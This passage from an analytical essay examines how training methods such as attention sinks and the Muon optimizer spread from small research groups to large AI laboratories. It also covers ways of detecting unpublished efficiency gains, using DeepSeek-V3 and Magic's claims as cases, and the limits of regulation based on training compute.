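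At about the same time, Guangxuan Xiao was an intern at Meta, working on long conversations with language models. He describes the work in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. When a program discarded the oldest tokens to save memory, the model began to produce nonsense. Xiao found that models put much of their unneeded attention on the first few tokens, which he called attention sinks. Keeping four of these tokens in memory at all times solved the problem.

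His group then trained small models to see whether a purpose-built sink would work better. A model trained with one learned sink token needed only that token as a sink. Miller's formula, which adds a fixed 1, wasn't enough, because a model trained with it still relied on several of the first tokens.

OpenAI's version replaces the 1 in Miller's formula with e^b, where each head learns its own b. The two formulas are the same when b is zero. MIT HAN Lab writes that OpenAI explicitly attributed the design to Xiao's work, but OpenAI's model card describes it only as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks". OpenAI may have read Miller's and Xiao's work, or it may have found the same fix independently.

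Attention sinks belong only in the broad count of small groups' methods, because Xiao began the work at Meta. If OpenAI did use Miller's idea, it clearly belongs in the strict count, since he had no computing budget for it. DeepSeek-V4 uses the same learned term, and DeepSeek cites OpenAI and Xiao but not Miller where it introduces the term. If that happens often, counts based on citations will miss some contributions from individuals.

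The table shows how long after publication OpenAI disclosed each method.

| Method | Where it came from | Published | Months until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Edinburgh | October 2019 | 70 |
| Rotary position embedding | Zhuiyi | April 2021 | 52 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford, Buffalo | May 2022 | 39 |
| Off-by-one softmax (similar method) | Evan Miller | July 2023 | 25 |
| YaRN | Nous Research, EleutherAI, Geneva | September 2023 | 23 |
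| Attention sinks (similar method) | MIT, Meta and others | September 2023 | 23 |

These figures are only upper limits on OpenAI's adoption lags, because OpenAI could have used RMSNorm in closed models for years before saying so.

By a rough count, the card cites 13 methods for the architecture, the number format and the attention calculation. Small groups produced four of them (31%), or five (38%) if Miller's idea counts. Both shares are higher than the 17% in Barnett's list, but the card leaves out most of the areas where small groups do worst, such as spreading training over many chips. Its account of pre-training also doesn't name the optimizer.

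OpenAI also knew that anyone could inspect these models, so it had good reason to build them from published parts and keep its own inventions for models that outsiders can't inspect. The card therefore shows that a closed laboratory finds outsiders' methods good enough to use, but not what share of the methods in its best models comes from outside.

### How methods travel

Anyone can read about a method in a paper, but to use it they still have to write and debug a program. Public code removes most of that work, and a shared library removes nearly all of it. Intel added Xiao's method to one of its libraries in October 2023, about a month after the paper, and users needed only three lines of code to use it. Hugging Face followed in December and NVIDIA in January 2024.

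That was unusually fast because Xiao's original method changes how a program runs an existing model, so nobody had to train a new one. A learned sink has to be present during training, and OpenAI's version appeared only in August 2025. A new optimizer also has to wait for someone's next training run, since it is useful only in training. PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks, has since added the Muon optimizer, so it is now easy to try.

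Models like GPT-3 spread faster because developers could build on earlier releases. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but kept the model private, and no other developer announced a comparable one for about a year. NVIDIA's public Megatron-LM code made it easier to train a model across many GPUs. BigScience, an open research collaboration, used such tools and its own experience with a smaller model to train BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Anyone who builds on a program like Megatron-LM also adopts the methods inside it, often without reading the original papers.

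Even with good tools, developers still needed hardware. EleutherAI had capable engineers and free GPUs from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its machines, but it couldn't get enough GPUs to train a model larger than 20 billion parameters. Everyone who trained a model like GPT-3 needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute, much more than they spent on salaries. In May 2022 Meta let researchers download its own version of GPT-3, OPT-175B, which probably gave more people direct access to a model of this kind than had ever built one.

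When a developer hires a researcher, it gains knowledge that papers leave out, such as which variants failed and which settings are fragile. Keller Jordan, who led the work on Muon, is now a researcher at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation. His move gave OpenAI access to what he had learned, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trains its models with Muon. Noah Amsel, one of the inventors of Polar Express, told the foundation that Microsoft Research and some developers of leading models use the method. He didn't name those developers, so outsiders can't check that part of his claim.

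An older example is Triton, a language for writing fast GPU programs, which Philippe Tillet published with two colleagues in 2019. The gpt-oss model card names Triton as one of the tools used for training and lists Tillet as a contributor.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that large laboratories follow the academic literature and recruit from universities, while some of their staff leave for smaller companies. Competitors can also learn from a result without seeing the method. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, though little about it was public. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

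### What slows adoption

The cost of retuning is one obstacle. Moonshot reduced it by rescaling Muon's updates, and DeepSeek copied the idea. Muon's update O for an n × m matrix has min(n, m) singular values, all close to 1. The squares of the entries of O therefore add up to about min(n, m), and since there are nm entries, their typical size (the root mean square) is

√(min(n, m) / nm) = 1/√max(n, m)

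For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, that is 1/128. Moonshot and DeepSeek multiply the update by √max(n, m), here 128, and then by a constant that matches the typical size of an AdamW update. This lets them reuse the learning rates and weight decay they had already found for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues consider the rule wrong, but it let developers switch without a full search for new settings. That may have mattered more for adoption than the last few per cent of efficiency.

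Some problems appear only at scale. Moonshot, a company with many more GPUs than Muon's inventors, found that plain Muon learned faster at first, but some parameters grew too large in long runs. Moonshot fixed this by adding weight decay. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay did more harm than good because the runs are too short for the problem to develop. The inventors therefore couldn't have found the fault on their own hardware.

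Developers may also have to rewrite the software that divides work among GPUs, which isn't necessary on a single machine. ZeRO, Microsoft's memory-sharing method, can split a matrix across several GPUs under AdamW, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* describes assigning complete matrices to GPUs in roughly equal loads, with no more than five matrices on each, and padding the uneven loads. The padding increased memory use by less than 10%. DeepSeek used a separate scheme for the mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small matrices.

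The largest risk is that the training run fails. Suppose a run costs K with the old method and K/g with a new one, where g is the compute-equivalent gain. If the new method fails with probability p, the developer has to start again with the old one and pay K as well. Switching saves money on average if

K/g + pK < K, which means p < 1 − 1/g

Switching to a new method with a gain of 1.1 is justified only if the chance of failure is below 9%. That limit rises to 29% for a gain of 1.4, and to 67% for a major advance with a gain of 3. Developers can accept more risk if they stop failing runs early, but should accept less if they can't tolerate a delay.

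Large laboratories may avoid risky methods because a leading laboratory trains few models at its largest scale. It can't count on successes to offset failures over many attempts, and one failure could set it back months while competitors advance. Epoch AI suggests that large laboratories may be cautious because failure costs them many times more. But a larger run also saves proportionally more if the method works, so cost alone can't explain the caution.

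Developers usually handle this by raising the scale in steps. Moonshot trained Moonlight with Muon five months before it published Kimi K2, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Each step reduces p but lengthens the lag, and only a developer with plenty of compute can run the later steps.

### Open models can catch up without the methods

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in overall performance. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model trailed by three to six months on reasoning tests. Muon, an optimizer used in V4, took 18 months to reach DeepSeek, longer than either estimated performance gap.

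These findings are compatible because the lag in performance measures how soon an open developer reaches the same scores by any means, including more compute, better data or different methods. The developer can also train on a leading model's answers, copying some of its abilities without learning how they were produced. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

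According to a guess in Epoch AI's essay, distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, narrows a tenfold difference in compute by several times but doesn't close it. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one.

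A four-month lag is therefore no evidence that closed laboratories' methods leak within four months, because an open developer could match an earlier closed model without knowing how to train it from scratch.

### Who gains when a method spreads

Epoch AI points out that if one developer has ten times as much compute as another and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the gap is still tenfold. The smaller developer narrows the gap only if it benefits more or sooner than the larger one.

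A new method gives its developer an advantage only until competitors copy it. A reasonable estimate of the gain from Muon is 1.4 times, and a developer would need about seven gains of that size to close a tenfold gap, because 1.4⁷ is 10.5. If competitors copied each one after nine months, the developer would have to find all seven within nine months, and the gains would have to multiply perfectly, which they rarely do. A threefold gain that stayed secret would cut the gap to 3.3 times. Secrecy can therefore help a small company catch up more than publication would, while a university group usually gains more from being read and cited.

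Gains that grow with scale widen the gap. With α and α′ again as the exponents of the old and new methods' loss curves, a developer with compute c and the new method does as well as one with compute proportional to c^(α′/α) and the old. A tenfold gap in hardware therefore becomes a gap of

10^(α′/α)

when both sides measure their compute in terms of the old method. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the LSTM and the transformer, 0.067 and 0.093, the result is 24. In terms of loss, the change is less dramatic. The smaller developer's reducible loss would be 24% above the larger one's with transformers, compared with 17% with LSTMs.

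A method whose gain shrinks with scale narrows the gap between smaller and larger developers. If it made the smaller developer 1.4 times as efficient and the larger one 1.1 times, a tenfold gap would fall to about eightfold. But Muon's gain may not shrink at all when it and the optimizer it is compared with are both well tuned, and the gains from the largest known advances grew with scale. The spread of methods is therefore more likely to help the largest developers keep their lead than to erase it.

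A small group has much better prospects if it wants to reach a fixed capability rather than lead the field. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling about threefold a year and compute per dollar keeps rising 1.3-fold, as in the trends Barnett cites, the cost of that result will fall about 3.9-fold each year. The table starts with the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at the rental prices used earlier.

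| Years later | Compute needed (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $21 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.4 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | $350,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | $23,000 |

The error in the first trend makes the later rows very uncertain. With the earlier range of about 1.8 to 6 times a year, the cost after three years could be anywhere from $44,000 to $1.6 million. The trend also includes gains from better training data, which a small group benefits from only if someone publishes the data. If much of the progress comes from methods that work best in large runs, costs will fall more slowly for the small models that most university groups train.

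## Detecting an advance that is not published

A small company may gain more from keeping a method secret than from publishing it. Outsiders then have no paper to check or code to rerun, so they can only infer the method from its effects. The group's model might perform better than its training compute should allow, cost very little to use, answer unusually fast or jump ahead on a hidden test. A large laboratory might suddenly buy the group or hire its staff. All of these signs also have ordinary explanations.

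### Signs and their ordinary explanations

The most direct sign of an unpublished advance is a model that performs better than its training compute would predict. Ho and colleagues' 2025 capability score can measure this. In their formula, C = k·ln F + b (C is the score, F is training compute and k is 0.168), a method that makes training ten times as efficient raises b by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold gain in efficiency equals about eight months of their progress.

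An analyst needs F to calculate b. Anyone can count the parameters of an open model, but only the developer knows how much text it was trained on. If the developer reports a tenth of the true compute, b comes out 0.39 too high, as if the developer had found a tenfold gain. Distillation has a similar effect, because F leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model being distilled. Better text also raises the score without any new algorithm.

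An ordinary model can look like a breakthrough when it is compared with one that was trained inefficiently. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold difference as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

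Prices are harder to interpret, because a company can charge less than its costs. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a million tokens. At the rental prices used earlier, with hardware running at 40% of peak speed, that costs about 16 cents. A company that charges 16 cents might have such a model, or it might have one with ten times as many active parameters and be paying 90% of the cost itself.

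A low price can also come from a method that saves resources only when the model is running. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, stores one short compressed record for each earlier token instead of separate records for every attention head. Fast answers might come from better chips, a smaller model or a program that drafts several tokens at once and then checks them together.

A sudden jump on a hidden test may mean that the questions leaked or that the model used far more compute per answer. Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem, tuning to well-known benchmarks. They compared models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with scores on benchmarks that those developers had not reported. Models scored 0.12 points higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often gave a difference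 as large. This suggests that such tuning is not a large problem overall, but a particular model could still have been tuned this way.

Acquisitions and hiring are the weakest evidence of an unpublished advance. A buyer may want the group's engineers, customers or chips, and investors often fund a team long before it has a result.

### A large claim with few details

A September 2026 claim by Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, shows how hard these signs are to read. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model before its later tuning, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic measured validation loss per byte of text, which allows fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. It then fitted a curve to its own training runs and calculated how much compute it would need to match each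 competitor.

| Test text | Gain over DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gain over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 35 |
| Computer science papers only | 120 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers only | 21 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 15 |

Even the lowest of these gains would be several times the size of a major advance if it came from a new algorithm. But Magic credits tens of changes to the architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, and names none of them. The gain over DeepSeek is nearly six times as large on computer science papers as on mathematics papers, which suggests the choice of training text matters a lot. Magic says it deliberately favours some subjects over others. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the worked solutions, so a developer that had trained on similar machine-written text would have an advantage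 on them.

Magic also reports a 24-fold gain over its previous version, from July. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the whole field improves 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate a 24-fold gain would take about three years. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the measurements of the competing models but not those of Magic's own models, which Magic has not released.

If Magic releases the model, outsiders can count its parameters and measure its loss on text of their choice. To confirm the training compute, they would also need to see the training records or repeat the run.

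Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team training models with a trillion parameters, but it has a substantial compute budget. One of its runs from early 2026 used 3.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of noticing

DeepSeek did publish its methods, so its models of December 2024 and January 2025 show how quickly people notice a surprising result when the information is public. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. By the 6ND rule, this training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It ran for less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. Including later training, the total was 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and ablations.

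The report describes the methods in enough detail for others to rewrite them. One example is how DeepSeek spreads work among the experts, the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that handle different tokens. Each token gets a score sᵢ for every expert i, and the program picks the experts with the highest values of

sᵢ + bᵢ

After each training step, the program lowers the bias bᵢ slightly if expert i had too many tokens and raises it if the expert had too few. The bias affects only which experts the program picks, not how much weight their outputs get. Earlier methods kept the load even by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek also released the trained parameters, though not the training data.

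Outsiders could check whether DeepSeek's figures were consistent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The reported hours also imply that each GPU ran at about 35% of an H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with the 40% that Meta reached for Llama 3.1. Neither check could detect extra text or failed runs that DeepSeek did not report.

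DeepSeek's work took about a month to draw wide attention. The company released V3 in late December and R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January. Eight days later Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, wrote that AI people on the social network X had talked about little else since R1 came out. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the fall in technology shares after R1's release to V3's apparent training cost and R1's low price. Investors could have read the training cost in December in the V3 report, which also mentioned that V3 had learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series.

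The size of the apparent jump depends on which model DeepSeek's V3 is compared with. According to Josephson, Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on the largest Llama 3.1, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used on V3. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred to compare V3 with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's to train", according to the extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. If that means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost about 4 to 9 times as much as V3.

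Amodei attributed the whole saving to normal progress. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he argued that costs fall about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should by then have been 3 to 4 times cheaper. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of 2 in compute, so a saving of about 8 times would be normal. Willison quotes his conclusion that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

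The factor of 2 is Amodei's own judgement, and he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. Without it, V3's saving would have been about one to three times the expected amount. That could include a real advance of perhaps threefold, but not the hundredfold change that some people inferred by comparing $6 million with the billions that American companies spend. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* also repeated a large ratio, putting V3's cost at a fiftieth of comparable models' cost.

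### Why DeepSeek is not a small group

DeepSeek is a large laboratory by computing budget. The popular story that a small start-up matched American laboratories for about $6 million leaves out most of the company's resources. Renting 2,048 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $36 million, and the cluster used for V3 was probably only part of DeepSeek's hardware. McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"* reports Amodei's view that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of high-end chips. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* adds his claim that the company's total spending was not very different from that of American AI laboratories. Those are a rival's estimates, but DeepSeek's own chief executive also said that it lacked advanced chips rather than money, as Sanderson and colleagues note.

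The shortage may still have encouraged better methods. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that export controls pushed Chinese engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently. A reader of Amodei's essay objected that he had ignored R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by trial and error without first imitating worked examples. If that was the real advance, comparing pre-training costs would not have revealed it.

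### Looking for an acceleration across all models

Analysts can also watch the whole field for a change of pace. Any single benchmark is a poor guide, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho and colleagues put their models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α·(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 3, GPT-4 (C = 1.60) would score 23% and GPT-5 (C = 2.65) would score 88%.

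Many of the models were tested on some of the same benchmarks, so the benchmarks can be compared. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 known scores. Adding the same number to every C and D would not change the predicted scores, so Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting D = 0 and α = 1 for one benchmark, WinoGrande. They leave out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

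One method for detecting an acceleration fits two joined straight lines to the capabilities of leading models over time, using a program to choose where the lines meet. It reports an acceleration if the later line is steep enough compared with the earlier one. In tests on simulated data in which the speed of progress suddenly doubled, detection took two to three months with moderate noise. Detection took about four times as long at the highest noise level as at the lowest.

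The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without any acceleration. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has really accelerated, and the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. After an alarm, the probability is only

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 21%

On real data, the program placed a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues required.

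This method would probably not detect a gain that stays inside one small group. Suppose the group has a hundredth of a leading developer's compute. With the same methods, its model would score 0.168 × ln 100, or 0.77 points, below the leader's. A secret tenfold gain would halve the gap to 0.39, but the model would still be behind, so the trend among leading models would not change. The group would need a hundredfold gain to match the leader, and it would also have to let others test the model on at least four benchmarks.

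Calculating b for every model would reveal the group's gain only if the group accurately disclosed its training compute. Otherwise, the trend would change only after large laboratories learned the method, and the change wouldn't show where they got it.

### Laboratories that look for a different way to learn

Some new companies are looking for gains that none of these measures would easily detect. Flapping Airplanes, for example, wants models to learn from far less data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people learn 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more efficiently than current models. A model that was 100,000 times more efficient would need about 150 million tokens to learn what DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion.

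The founders are considering new loss functions and a replacement for gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its error. Sequoia, an investor, argues that data, rather than compute, now limits progress. According to Blasting News' *Flapping Airplanes* (2026), the founders expect their models to be most useful where data is scarce, as in science and robotics, and accept that their ideas may fail. In *Better Wings*, GV, another investor, praises the company for hiring mathematics olympiad contestants and others who have not yet absorbed the usual belief in scale.

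Flapping Airplanes has few people but a large budget. It raised $180 million in January 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. At $3 per GPU-hour, half of the money it raised would buy about as much computing time as Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A similar company, Core Automation, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, left OpenAI because he felt that this kind of research was no longer a priority there.

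The valuation is weak evidence of whether Flapping Airplanes has found anything. In July 2026 *Flapping Airplanes*, an entry in NeuronFeed's directory of start-ups, still described the company's research directions as secret, and the company seems to have published no papers or test results by October. If it finds a method that needs less data but more compute, its models may look inefficient when measured by training compute. Outsiders might first notice unusually good results in a field with little public data, but a private dataset would explain those equally well.

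### Rules based on training compute

Hidden advances matter for regulation because some rules and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute appeals to regulators because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which authorities can detect and count, and because a few companies dominate key steps in making those chips. Algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

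Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A group with a tenfold efficiency gain could build an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rule wouldn't apply. Capable open models already fall below this threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the threshold, yet it matched GPT-4o in DeepSeek's tests. By Magic's count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under 10²⁵. Developers can also improve reasoning models' answers by using more compute after training, which the rule doesn't count.

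Regulators can lower the threshold as methods improve, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such controls periodically. But regulators can adjust only for progress they know about. If they lower the threshold 2.8-fold each year to match the field's estimated rate, they need about 2.2 years to make up for a hidden tenfold gain. A lower threshold also covers more harmless work. At 10²³ FLOP, the rule would apply to runs that use about $210,000 of rented computing, including the university-led study of annealing. Exempting small-scale computing, as Sastry and colleagues want, would limit how far the threshold can fall.

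Another reply is that an efficient method still needs a lot of hardware to have its full effect. A large laboratory that adopts the method keeps its lead, so the most capable models would still be above the threshold. Running many copies of a model also takes many chips, so a small group could use its model only on a limited scale unless it released the parameters.

That reply works for a rule aimed at the most capable models, but not if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability that a small training run can reach. Sastry and colleagues warn about specialised models that are dangerous despite using little compute. Testing what models can do would address this more directly than counting FLOP. But regulators can test only the models they know about, and they may have no reason to look at a group working on a few hundred rented GPUs.
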